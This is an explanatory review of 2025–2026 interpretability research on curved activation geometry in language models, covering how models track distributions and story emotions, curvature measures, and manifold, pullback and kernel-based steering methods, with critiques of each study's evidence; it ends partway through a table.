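These two curves don't determine the activations for other combinations of mean and spread. Adding the displacements for a new mean and a new spread to the point for a mean of 500 and a spread of 100 did not give the true centroids. A curve that fits the mean at a spread of 100 may therefore be wrong at a spread of 200, much as a curve from one token position may be wrong at another.

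### What happens when the numbers change

To see how the belief changes, Sarfati and colleagues drew the first 1,000 numbers from a distribution with mean 300, then switched the mean to 700, keeping the spread at 100. The mean of Llama's output moved quickly to 700, but the spread first grew well beyond 100 and took about 300 tokens to return to it.

For comparison, they calculated what an observer would predict who assumes that all the numbers come from one unchanging normal distribution. After $n_1$ numbers with mean 300 and $n_2$ with mean 700, and $t = n_1 + n_2$ in total, this observer's prediction has approximately

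$$\text{mean} = \frac{300\,n_1 + 700\,n_2}{t}, \qquad \text{spread} = \sqrt{100^2 + 400^2\,\frac{n_1 n_2}{t^2}}.$$

| Numbers since the switch | Observer's mean | Observer's spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 |
| 100 | 336 | 152 |
| 300 | 392 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 224 |

Llama adapts much faster, so it can't be weighting all the numbers equally. Its behavior could still be consistent with Bayesian reasoning, because a Bayesian observer who thought the source might change would also discount the old numbers.

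The researchers describe a fast timescale for the mean and a slow one for the spread, and interpret the wide phase as uncertainty about what the data represent. A single fading memory could produce both timescales. Suppose the output is a mixture that takes a share *w* from the new distribution and the rest from the old one. Its mean is $300 + 400w$ and its variance is $100^2 + 400^2\,w(1-w)$. When *w* reaches 0.95, the mean is 680, close to its final value of 700, but the standard deviation is 133, a third above its final value of 100. The shape of the output during the transition would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a mixture has peaks at 300 and 700, while general uncertainty would more likely give one wide peak.

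In activation space, the trajectory left the region for mean 300, passed through states with a wide spread and settled in the region for mean 700. It did not follow the curve of means at a spread of 100, which shows where the activations for different means lie once the belief has settled.

The route also depends on what came before. In a longer test, the researchers alternated between the two means in ten blocks of 1,000 numbers. Later switches produced faster and more direct transitions, which they take as early evidence that the model learns that the source keeps switching. But later switches also come at later token positions and after more numbers of both types. A list that first switches after 9,000 numbers would help separate the effect of experience from that of position.

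### A family of probes for one quantity

Sarfati and colleagues probed for the mean using linear field probing, which other researchers had proposed in 2025. This method trains one direction for each of several values, whereas an ordinary linear probe would use a single direction for all values. It then examines how its directions relate to one another.

They trained a classifier to say which of the nine means, from 300 to 700, an activation came from. It computes a score for each mean,

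$$f(h, \mu) = w_\mu \cdot h,$$

and chooses the highest. The nine directions $w_\mu$ are the field. If nine separate labels such as "cat" and "horse" replaced the means, there would be no reason for these directions to follow any order. For the means they did:

- Accuracy on held-out activations rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last.
- Directions for neighbouring means were similar, and the similarity changed smoothly with distance.
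- The direction for 350 could be approximated by interpolation between trained directions on either side.
- A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 got worse at separating two neighbouring means the further they were from that pair.

A straight representation could also produce the last result, which the researchers regard as evidence that the representation is curved and that no single direction works everywhere. A probe that separates 300 from 350 puts its boundary at about 325. Given 400 and 450, it would put both on the upper side and score 50%, even if all the means lay in order along one line. Showing curvature would require keeping the probe's direction and fitting a new boundary for each pair.

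The directions that best read out a value also need not follow the shape that the activations form. If activations wind up a spiral staircase, their height increases steadily, so a single vertical direction reads that height perfectly even though the staircase is curved. Sarfati and colleagues make this distinction, which is why they treat steering along the activations and steering with the probes as separate methods.

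### Steering across the curve or along it

Suppose the goal is to change a belief with mean 300 into one with mean 500 and leave the spread at 100. Linear steering takes the centroids $\bar h_{300}$ and $\bar h_{700}$ and moves each activation halfway along the straight line between them:

$$h + 0.5\,(\bar h_{700} - \bar h_{300}).$$

Sarfati and colleagues did this at the last layer. The mean of the output moved towards 500 as intended, but the spread grew far beyond 100. They say this happened because the centroids lie on a curve, so the straight line between two of them passes through activations that don't correspond to any normal distribution with a spread of 100.

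The curve can't be the whole explanation. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation to a standard length. The log-probabilities are then a linear function of the rescaled activation, apart from a constant. If we ignore the rescaling, an activation halfway between two others gives the average of their log-probabilities. The table shows this for two exact normal distributions with a spread of 100. Each value is relative to the distribution's peak.

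| Next number | Mean 300 | Mean 700 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | −8 | −4 |
| 500 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 700 | −8 | 0 | −4 |

The average is 2 higher for 500 than for the other two numbers, exactly as it would be for a normal distribution with mean 500 and spread 100. The rescaling would usually make the result narrower, so if Llama's outputs were exactly normal, linear steering would not widen them. The widening probably comes from numbers far from the mean. If Llama gives these too much probability, so that −8 becomes −5, the averages are −2.5, −2 and −2.5, and the distribution is almost flat.

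The alternative is to fit a smooth curve (a spline) through the nine centroids and move the activations along it. The output's spread then stayed close to 100 while its mean shifted towards 500. This is a simple case of manifold steering, which researchers have also applied to the days of the week.

Steering to a mean of exactly 500 is expected to work, because one of the nine centroids comes from lists with that mean and the spline passes through it, so the steered activation ends up near a point that the model already maps to the intended output. Means between the centroids test the spline better, and lists with a different spread would be a harder test still, because the two curves don't simply add up. Steering at the last layer also makes the task easier, because no attention follows it and a change there affects only the prediction at that comma.

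The experimenters aimed to keep the spread constant when steering, but the model does not do this when its own belief changes. After the switch from 300 to 700, it passed through wide distributions on its own. A steering path can therefore give cleaner outputs than linear steering even if it doesn't imitate the model's own transition.

The probes gave similar results. Adding the difference between the directions for 700 and 300 widened the output. Sarfati and colleagues then combined the nine directions with weights that changed smoothly with the target mean. This kept the spread nearly constant, but only between about 300 and 500.

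A researcher who independently reproduced the study with the same model found the same curves, path after the switch and advantage for steering along the spline. However, interpolated probe directions matched the trained ones much less closely than Sarfati and colleagues had reported, even when the researcher used their code. Sarfati and colleagues had also found that the number of dimensions spanned by the probe directions grew through the layers, then fell at the last one. That fall disappeared when the researcher trained the probes with a different algorithm, so it is at least partly a product of the fitting. The steering result looks reliable in this setting, but Sarfati and colleagues tested only numbers and say that extending it to ordinary language is an open problem.

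### Following the mood of a story

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) moved closer to ordinary language by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short synthetic stories and following six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. Because these emotions are a matter of judgement, they used the model's own ratings as the reference.

After each sentence, the researchers asked the model how happy or sad the story was so far, on a scale from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and divided the result by 10. If the model gives a probability of one half each to 4 and 6, the rating is 0.5. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped further down and finally rescues them. The happiness rating dropped when he fell, and the sadness rating rose when he found the creatures.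 At the end, happiness rose and sadness fell.

In a separate pass, the model read the story without any question about emotions, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence. They plotted these activations in two dimensions using UMAP, fitted to the sentences with the highest ratings for each emotion. Joining a story's points in order gives its path.

A path on such a map could look meaningful by chance, since UMAP distorts distances and readers already know the plot. The best evidence that the path is meaningful comes from linear probes at layer 9. After training on 2,500 stories, they predicted the ratings in new stories with a typical error of 0.09, or about one point on the scale from 0 to 10. The activations evidently contained much of the information in the answers the model would have given if asked. Goodfire's post about the work, *Meandering on Manifolds*,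 gives this result as the reason for trusting the ratings. Comparing the probes with always guessing the average rating would show how good an error of 0.09 is.

The layout of the map is harder to interpret. Bigelow and colleagues built one map from the ratings and another from the activations, and the distances between the six emotions in the two maps correlated at 0.92. Distances on the ratings map also correlated at 0.93 with those from human judgements, which place emotion words by how positive and how energetic they are. Both values are high, but six emotions have only 15 distances between them. Six arbitrary concepts, chosen as a control because they should have no clear structure, still gave a correlation of 0.71 between their two maps.

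That control suggests some of the agreement comes from the method. The researchers placed each concept at the average position of the sentences that scored highest for it. If sentences that score high for sadness often score high for anger too, the two averages share sentences, which brings the emotions closer together on either map.

Steering provides causal evidence, since adding a difference-of-means vector at a single layer changed the ratings. Adding probe directions across seven layers also changed them, but adding one at a single layer had little effect, which the researchers attribute to later layers correcting the change. Pushing towards sadness also raised anger and lowered happiness. How strongly a push towards one emotion affected another was related to the distance between them on the map of ratings, with a correlation of 0.65. The map's layout therefore carries some information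 about how the model responds, although all of these interventions moved activations in straight lines rather than along the map.

The probes might also track something simpler than the state of the story, such as the mood of the latest sentence. When a character falls into a hole, the sentence is gloomy and the story becomes gloomier, so a probe's score would fall whichever of the two it tracked. Comparing the scores for each sentence in its story and on its own would show how much they depend on the earlier text. Endings would be especially informative, because a sad story can end with a cheerful sentence.

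### Measuring how sharply a path turns

So far, a path has meant readings of one chosen concept. One can also describe the movement of the whole activation without choosing a concept, by measuring how sharply it turns. If $x_k$ is the activation at token *k* in some layer, the step to the next token is $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$. The curvature is the angle between successive steps:

$$c_k = \arccos \frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k \rVert \, \lVert v_{k+1} \rVert}.$$

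If three activations are at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1), the steps between them are (2, 0) and (1, 1). The steps have a dot product of 2 and lengths of 2 and 1.41, so the cosine is 0.71 and the path turns by 45 degrees. The angle would be 0 if the third activation were at (4, 0) and 180 degrees if it were back at (0, 0).

*Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) brought this measure from vision research to language models. A straight path should make future activations easier to predict, because extending the last step gives a guess at the next activation. The guess is exact only if the steps are also the same length, which the angle doesn't measure.

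Hosseini and colleagues updated this work in 2026 with Gemma-2-27B. They averaged the angles over a text and defined straightening as the average at the first layer minus the average at a later layer. On 600 story passages, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25 and then declined. It was much weaker when they shuffled the tokens, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

In the word-grid task, paths straightened as the context grew, and straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores the model gave to correct next words. But that correlation comes from only five context lengths, and any two quantities that rise steadily with context would correlate strongly.

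Prompts with a few worked examples gave a different result. Hosseini and colleagues divided each example into a question such as "Q: Latvia", the formatting before the answer, and the answer "Riga". As the number of examples grew, the path through the formatting became steadily straighter. The path through the answer did not, even though they analysed only prompts that the model got right. In a riddle task, the answer path became less straight with more examples. Paths seem to straighten when the continuation is predictable, rather than whenever the model learns. The researchers did not intervene on straightness, so their results do not show that a straighter path helps the model to predict.

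They also found that a stretch of seven tokens occupied fewer dimensions when the context was longer. This doesn't conflict with the finding from *Priors in Time* that dimension rises along a text, because that study compared activations from different texts at the same position, whereas this one compared successive activations within one text.

Straightening is a difference between layers, so a large value doesn't imply a straight path. If the average angle falls from 120 to 90 degrees, straightening is 30 degrees, but the path still turns by 90 degrees on average at each token. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that direction almost never persists from one word to the next at the layer it found most predictive. It concludes that models represent the path of a text without using it, because they in effect compute each word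 afresh. The first-layer heads that count characters fit this description. However, the study's main evidence concerns human reading, and the model could still carry forward a smaller part of the activation even if the direction of the whole persists only weakly. *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that brain responses in people listening to speech also became straighter from lower auditory areas to higher areas.

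Low curvature isn't always a good sign when the goal is to follow a particular concept. When a line ends, for example, the character count drops to zero, and a faithful trajectory has to turn back sharply. High curvature also doesn't necessarily mean that a state is changing. Once Llama's estimate of the mean has settled at 500, its activations may just scatter around one point from comma to comma. In a high-dimensional space, such scatter produces angles of about 120 degrees between consecutive steps, even though the estimate is steady. Measuring the angles only within the directions that encode the concept, and also reporting the length of the steps, would avoid some of these mistakes.

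Curvature also varies within a sentence, which affects studies that sample only some tokens. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) aligned activations from stories at their sentence boundaries. The path straightened briefly at the last word of a sentence, where the activations also varied in the most directions locally. The largest change from one token to the next came at the start of the new sentence. Emotion paths built from the last token of each sentence therefore compare equivalent positions, but those positions are unusual, and the paths leave out the tokens where the activations change most.

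## How does manifold steering work, and where does it take its measurements?

Manifold steering moves an activation along a curve through a concept's centroids instead of straight from one centroid to another. Sarfati and colleagues did this with the mean of a list of numbers. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, applied it to weekdays, months, letters, ages and word grids. They argue that the curve in activation space has a counterpart in the model's answers, and that moving an activation along the curve moves the answers along that counterpart.

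### From 49 prompts to a curve

The main example uses questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with "A:" on the next line. Seven starting days and spans of one to seven days give 49 prompts, seven for each correct answer. The researchers ran these prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and built a curve, the activation manifold, in four steps.

1. Take the activation at the last token of each prompt, at layer 28 of 32. They chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer.
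2. Use PCA to reduce the 4,096 entries of each activation to 64.
3. Average the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the Wednesday centroid.
4. Draw a cubic spline exactly through the seven centroids and back to the start.

For the days of the week, each centroid's angle in the first two principal components determines its place along the spline, so the order comes from the activations. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order, and the curve is open.

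This circle shows which day is the answer. It appears at a later token than the circle Engels and colleagues found, which is at the day's own token and shows which day the question mentions.

Reducing each activation to 64 entries loses no information in the weekday task, because 49 activations can differ from one another in at most 48 directions. It may lose some in the ages task, which has 909 prompts.

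### A second curve for the answers

At the same token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Wurgaft and colleagues added up the probabilities for the different spellings of each day and grouped everything else as "other". This gives eight probabilities for each prompt. Averaging them across prompts with the same correct answer gives seven centroids, one per day, in what they call behaviour space.

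To measure distances there, they used Hellinger coordinates, which are the square roots of the probabilities. The distance between distributions *p* and *q* is

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q \rVert.$$

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible outcome. For example, taking square roots turns the distributions (0.64, 0.36) and (0.36, 0.64) into (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which gives a Hellinger distance of 0.2.

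Because the probabilities add up to one, every distribution lies on a sphere of radius one in these coordinates. An ordinary spline would leave the sphere between centroids, where its points would not correspond to valid distributions. The researchers therefore fitted the spline in a plane that touches the sphere, then mapped it back onto the sphere to get the curve they call the behaviour manifold.

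Llama's output probabilities for weekdays also form a loop. When its top answer is Monday, it gives more of the remaining probability to Sunday and Tuesday than to Thursday. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the match with the loop in the activations striking because the two shapes could have differed.

The match is less surprising because it was measured at layer 28, only a few layers before the output. By that point, the activation at the last token must already contain most of what determines the answer, so similar answers are likely to have similar activations. A match in the middle of the model would be stronger evidence of a shared structure.

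### Comparing distances on the two curves

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the match by correlating the length of the activation curve between pairs of points with the length of the behaviour curve between the corresponding points. They then repeated the test using straight-line distances between the activations.

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
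| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They conclude that the curves are approximately isometric, meaning that distances on one are proportional to distances on the other.

For letters and ages, the near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they look. If every age were equally far from every other in both the activations and the answers, neither would contain any trace of numerical order. Curves drawn through the ages in order would still have steps of about equal length, so the distance from 20 to 50 would be about 30 steps on both curves, and the correlation would be close to 1. Straight-line distances would all be equal and predict nothing. Repeating the calculation with the ages in a shuffled order would show how much of the 0.999 comes from the model.

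The weekday result also benefits from this effect. But the researchers did not impose the order of the days on the activation curve, so the curve's calendar order is a finding.

### Moving along the line or along the curve

Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the centroids at the start and end, and let *r* run from 0 to 1 along the path. The two kinds of steering use

$$\pi_{\text{linear}}(r) = (1-r)\,h_0 + r\,h_1,$$

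$$\pi_{\text{manifold}}(r) = s\big((1-r)\,u_0 + r\,u_1\big).$$

Here *s* maps a place on the curve to an activation, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the places of the two centroids. The first formula interpolates evenly between activations, while the second interpolates evenly between places on the curve.

Suppose the 12 months lie on a circle of radius one, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). A place on the curve is then an angle, and $s(u) = (\cos u, \sin u)$. To turn activations into answers, give each month a score of five times the dot product between the activation and that month's point, then convert the scores to probabilities as a language model does. This is what happens on the way from January to July:

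| Share of the way | Straight path | Most likely month | Curved path | Most likely month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | January, 45% | (1, 0) | January, 45% |
| 1/3 | (0.33, 0) | January, 24% | (0.5, 0.87) | March, 45% |
| 1/2 | (0, 0) | All tied, 8% each | (0, 1) | April, 45% |
| 2/3 | (−0.33, 0) | July, 24% | (−0.5, 0.87) | May, 45% |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | July, 45% | (−1, 0) | July, 45% |

The straight path crosses the centre of the circle, where the activation favours no month. The top answer jumps from January to July without passing through the spring, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation".

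### What the two paths did to Llama's answers

For every ordered pair of days, the researchers placed 50 points along each path. For each point, they replaced the activation at the last token and let the model finish its computation. They repeated this in 16 randomly chosen prompts with various correct answers and averaged the resulting distributions. Because the method replaces the activation, even the linear version differs from the usual practice of adding a fixed vector to the existing one.

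Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the line. In some tasks, words unrelated to the concept had a higher combined probability near the midpoint than any single answer did.

To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each output distribution *p* was from the nearest point *q* on the behaviour curve. They used the Bhattacharyya distance,

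$$d_{BC}(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i},$$

which is 0.04 for the two distributions in the earlier example. Adding it up over the 50 points gives what they call the energy of the path, where a low value means that the outputs resemble those the model produces without steering. For weekdays, the energy was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. The figures were 0.36 and 1.09 for months, 2.42 and 6.95 for letters, and 5.21 and 13.49 for ages. On average, the curve was better by a factor of 2.8.

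Part of this advantage follows from how the spline is constructed, as it did with the lists of numbers. The spline from Tuesday to Friday passes exactly through the centroids for Wednesday and Thursday, and with 91 ages, almost every point on the path is close to a centroid. A harder test would be to fit the spline without Wednesday and check whether steering along it still makes the model answer "Wednesday" at some point.

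The energy also counts ordinary uncertainty as unnatural. In a further experiment, asking Llama-3.1-70B about spans of up to 20 days made its answers less certain. The researchers grouped the centroids by span and found a series of circles, stacked into a curved cylinder. Steering around the circles for the three groups with shorter spans kept the days in order, and the probabilities were more spread out for longer spans. So some of the model's states produce uncertain answers even without steering. A straight path through the middle of one circle may come close to such states, but they would count as errors when measured against a behaviour curve fitted only to easy questions.

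A less important difference is that linear steering replaced the whole activation, while manifold steering changed only its 64 principal components. This makes no difference in the weekday and letter tasks, which have 49 and 48 prompts, if the PCA used all the prompts, because their activations are then identical outside the 64 components. In the age task, it could have affected the comparison.

### From answers back to activations

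If the two curves correspond, it should be possible to recover the activation curve from the answers. Wurgaft and colleagues took a path along the behaviour curve, such as from Thursday to Sunday, and marked 20 target distributions on it. An optimiser then searched for activations that would make the model produce those distributions. It started from the straight line between the two centroids and could change only the first 32 principal components. The researchers call the result the pullback path because it carries the geometry of the answers back into activation space.

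An R² of 1 would mean that every point lay on the manifold-steering path. Pullback paths scored 0.77 for weekdays (compared with 0.42 for the straight line), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24).

This result is stronger evidence than the energy. The optimiser never used the spline, and many activations can produce the same eight probabilities, so nothing forced its path to bend towards the curve. However, the recovery is only partial, especially for ages. The score also ignores directions in which the manifold-steering path hardly varies, so a pullback path could move far in those directions without affecting the score.

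For every task except weekdays, the researchers also had to penalise activations with unusual lengths to keep the optimiser from taking what they call a "high-norm shortcut". Such shortcuts suggest that activations far from the curve can also produce the right answers, so the curve may not be the only route to natural outputs, even if the model's own activations lie on it.

### Grids and a car on a hill

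Weekdays need only one coordinate. To test a case with two, Wurgaft and colleagues used the word grids of Park and colleagues, in which only the prompt determines how the words are arranged. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks of 2,048 words on a 5×5 grid and on a cylinder with 9×9 places.

The researchers fitted a surface instead of a curve, using thin-plate splines, which bend as little as possible while passing through every centroid. They supplied each word's coordinates in the graph. In activation space, the 5×5 grid was shaped roughly like part of a sphere, which they attribute to the walk visiting inner places more often than outer ones.

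Distances along the activation surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the behaviour surface for both graphs. For straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder. Changing one coordinate moved the model's predictions up or down the grid with almost no horizontal shift, and the other did the same horizontally, with almost no vertical shift. Linear steering again jumped between the endpoints. These averages come from only five prompts, but they show that the method can control two properties separately when the researcher knows the coordinates.

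Another experiment used a small video model that predicts the next frame as a car rolls through a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line gave blurred or ambiguous frames. The distance correlations, 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 in a straight line, add little evidence. The researchers computed the "output" distribution over car positions from the activation's distances to centroids on that same curve, so the activation and output curves were almost certain to match. The frames are better evidence because the model's own decoder generated them.

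### One layer, one token, one prediction

In all the language tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve at the same token at which they later steered.

| Task | Token they read and changed | Output they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | The colon in "A:" | Probabilities of the days or months |
| Letters | "letter" in "The result is letter" | Probabilities of the letters |
| Ages | "is" in "Bob is" | Probabilities of the ages |
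| Word grids | The last word of the walk | Probabilities of the words in the graph |

The paper's task appendix places the readings for the first three rows at the "answer-token position", while its steering appendix refers to the last token. Both must mean the last token of the prompt, since the model predicts the answer there. For the grids, the researchers grouped the last-token activations by the word's place in the graph. Park and colleagues had instead averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens.

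The intervention therefore directly changes only the activation at layer 28 and the final position. This change affects the remaining layers at that position, but there are no later tokens for it to affect. Earlier tokens keep their original activations, and the last layers can still attend to them.

The measured behaviour is a single next-token distribution. The energy, the distance correlations and the pullback path all depend on it, and none of them uses text the model generates afterwards. Wurgaft and colleagues say this focus keeps the analysis manageable, and they list the omission of longer outputs as a limitation. They also chose tasks in which the answer is a value of the concept, so a single word can show that the model has switched from Tuesday to Wednesday. Other behaviours, such as sycophancy, may only show over a whole reply.

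### Steering as a choice of distance

Wurgaft and colleagues describe linear, manifold and pullback steering as shortest paths under three definitions of length. For a path π, they define

$$L_G(\pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\pi(r)^{\top}\, G(\pi(r))\, \dot\pi(r)}\; dr,$$

where $\dot\pi$ is the direction and speed of movement, and the matrix *G*, called a Riemannian metric, sets the cost of moving in each direction at each point. If *G* is the identity matrix everywhere, length is ordinary length and the shortest path is a straight line.

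In manifold steering, *G* makes distances shorter where natural activations are common and longer where they are rare, so the shortest path stays near them. The spline only approximates this path by joining average activations. Few natural activations may lie between those averages, since Gupta and colleagues found separate clusters when they looked at the tokens for the days themselves.

For pullback steering, the cost depends on how much a movement changes the answer:

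$$G_F = J^{\top} J + \epsilon I.$$

The matrix *J* measures how much each output, in Hellinger coordinates, changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. The small constant ε adds a slight penalty to movements that leave the answer unchanged.

### Learning the distance instead of drawing the curve

A spline requires labelled centroids and a decision about whether the concept forms a loop or an open line. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) aimed to avoid both by learning an approximation to $G_F$. They trained an encoder, a small neural network, to map each activation to a short code so that the distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the model's answers to the corresponding prompts. The method needs a list of the possible answers, such as the seven days, but not the correct answer to each prompt or the order of the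 days.

The steering path starts as 50 steps along the straight line between two activations. An optimiser then adjusts the points between the endpoints to shorten the path, with its length measured using the encoder. In principle, the endpoints can be any two activations, whereas the spline only connects points that lie on it. In the experiments, however, Oozeer and colleagues used labelled centroids as endpoints, so only the geometry between them was label-free.

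They compared the methods on the four arithmetic tasks. The table shows each method's energy, where lower is better. The scale may differ from that of Wurgaft and colleagues, so these values can be reliably compared only with each other.

| Task | Number of answers | Straight line | Labelled spline | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 |
| Months | 12 | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 |
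| Letters | 22 | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 |

The learned path gave more natural outputs on the two tasks with few answers and less natural ones on the other two. On ages, it passed through 14% of the intermediate values, compared with 95% for the spline.

In this rerun, the spline improves surprisingly little on the straight line, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found a large advantage in every task. But neither baseline steered the model well here. At the end of a weekday path, the target day was the top answer in only 29% of cases for both. If neither path moves the model much, comparing them gives little evidence about which shape is better.

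The prompts may be responsible. Oozeer and colleagues rephrased each weekday question 21 ways, giving 1,029 prompts, and 64 components no longer capture all the differences between that many activations. Changing only those components could leave enough of the original activation to prevent steering. The model may also have differed, because the researchers name the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in one part of the paper and the base model in another.

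This affects the learned path's results too, because the learned method replaced all 4,096 entries of the activation while the baselines changed only the 64 components. At the end of a weekday path, the target day had a probability of 0.202 with the learned method and 0.049 with either baseline. Every path to Thursday ends at Thursday's centroid, so the difference must come from how much of the activation each method replaces, not from the path's shape. Other encoders that Oozeer and colleagues trained on the 64 components had almost no steering effect. The obvious comparison is a straight line that replaces the whole activation, which the researchers list as a next step.

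They also checked the encoder against the exact $G_F$ for weekdays. The two paths had the same energy and differed by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. This agreement supports the encoder if both paths curve, but both searches started from the straight line, so the paths would also agree if neither had moved far from it. Reporting how far they moved would show which is the case.

Oozeer and colleagues read and replaced the layer 28 activation at the last token of the prompt, and measured a single next-token distribution.

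### Curved steps for traits

Power-seeking and rudeness don't come with a list of ordered values through which to draw a spline. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, needed only two sets of examples, with and without the trait. Their method uses kernel PCA, which performs PCA in an expanded space that also contains products of the activation's entries. The kernel

$$k(x,y) = (x \cdot y + \gamma)^p$$

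gives dot products in that space without constructing it. With two entries and *p* = 2, the expanded space includes $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$. The equation of a circle, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, is then linear, and a straight step in the expanded space can correspond to a curved one among the activations.

The researchers compute the average of each set in this space and take the direction *z* from one average to the other. If φ maps an activation into the space and $\phi^{-1}$ maps it approximately back, Curveball steering changes *h* to

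$$\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) + \alpha z\big) + \big[h - \phi^{-1}(\phi(h))\big].$$

The term in square brackets restores whatever the mapping lost. Although *z* and the strength α are fixed, the change depends on the starting activation, unlike in linear steering.

Raval and colleagues compared curveball steering with linear steering on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For four behaviours, they measured how much steering raised the probability of the matching answer to a multiple-choice question. For four traits, a language model scored open-ended replies from 0 to 100. Curveball steering did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one.

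The results for Curveball steering vary widely. In Llama, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering, but it raised the rudeness score by only 26 points, compared with 86. In Phi, it raised the probability of corrigible answers, which accept correction by humans, by 93 percentage points, compared with 2 for linear steering. The method seems useful for some multiple-choice behaviours, but the results don't support a general advantage for open-ended traits.

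Curvature may not be the reason for the successes either. On artificial data, Curveball steering stayed closer to the data than linear steering did, and its advantage grew with the curvature. To measure curvature in real activations, Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress activations into short codes and reconstruct them. They divided the shortest distance through the reconstructed activations by the straight-line distance between the codes, and treated ratios other than 1 as evidence of curvature. But the scale of the codes is arbitrary, so if reconstruction doubled every distance, the ratio would be 2 even in a flat space. Variation in the ratio is more informative than its average, though uneven stretching of a flat space could also cause this variation.

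At each step of generation, Curveball steering modifies the activation at the newest token, so it acts at many positions over a long reply. It uses the same expanded space and direction *z* at every position, although both were derived from only one activation per training example.

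## How far does manifold steering answer the objection to single positions?

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves at the last token of a prompt, steered at that token and measured the probabilities of the next word. This design is open to three separate objections. A curve fitted at one token may not fit the activations at another. Changing the probabilities of one word smoothly may not give control over a whole passage. And a curve through average activations may only show a result of the model's computation, without explaining how the model produces it.

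### Carrying a curve to another token

The best reply to the objection about other tokens is that the original claim doesn't depend on results at those tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues asked whether the shape of the activations affects the answer, and the token where the model gives its answer is the right place to test that. But they also call steering along manifolds "the principled form of activation-based intervention", and a general method has to work at more than one position in a prompt.

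The weekday test covers even less variety than one would expect from 16 prompts. Manifold steering overwrites the 64 principal components, which contain every difference between the prompts' activations at the last token. After steering, the activation at that token is the same in all 16 prompts, and only the earlier tokens still differ. At another token, the part of the activation outside the 64 components would also be different, and nobody knows whether the curve would still work there.

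Overwriting also makes the method sensitive to where the curve lies. Suppose a researcher fits the curve at a token position where January is at (1, 0) and July is at (−1, 0). At a later token, the whole circle has shifted by (5, 5), so January is at (6, 5) and July is at (4, 5). Replacing the January activation with the old July point puts it at (−1, 0), far from the new circle. Adding the difference between the two old points, (−2, 0), to the January activation instead gives (4, 5), July's new position.

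So a curve may carry over better when it is used to calculate differences to add, rather than points to move to. Some evidence supports this. Gupta and colleagues found that context mostly shifts all seven weekdays together, and adding a difference can still work after such a shift. To change the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues added differences taken from a curve averaged over many positions. Rotation would still be a problem. If the later circle had also turned by 90 degrees, January would be at (5, 6), and adding (−2, 0) would move it off the circle, to a point whose nearest month is March.

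### How a change at one token reaches the others

Steering at more tokens is not just a larger version of steering at one, because later tokens attend to the altered ones. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector $\delta_j$ to the activation at each token *j*. If the attention weights stay the same, and we ignore the rescaling of activations between layers, the output of the next attention head at token *s* changes by

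$$\sum_{j \le s} a_{s,j}\, \delta_j W.$$

If only token *t* changes, by δ, a later token *s* receives a change of $a_{s,t}\,\delta W$ through attention. If its attention weight on *t* is 0.05, it receives a twentieth of $\delta W$. If every token changes by δ, the later token receives the full $\delta W$ because the attention weights add up to one, and δ is also added to its own activation.

Steering each generated token lies between these cases. Its effect grows over the reply even if the push stays constant. With a 30-token prompt and evenly spread attention, altered tokens receive a quarter of the attention after ten generated tokens and half after 30.

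In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) indicate how large these differences are. They added difference-of-means vectors at different sets of tokens and recorded the smallest strength at which most outputs began to break down into nonsense or repetition.

| Tokens steered | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
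| Every generated token | 50 | 80 |
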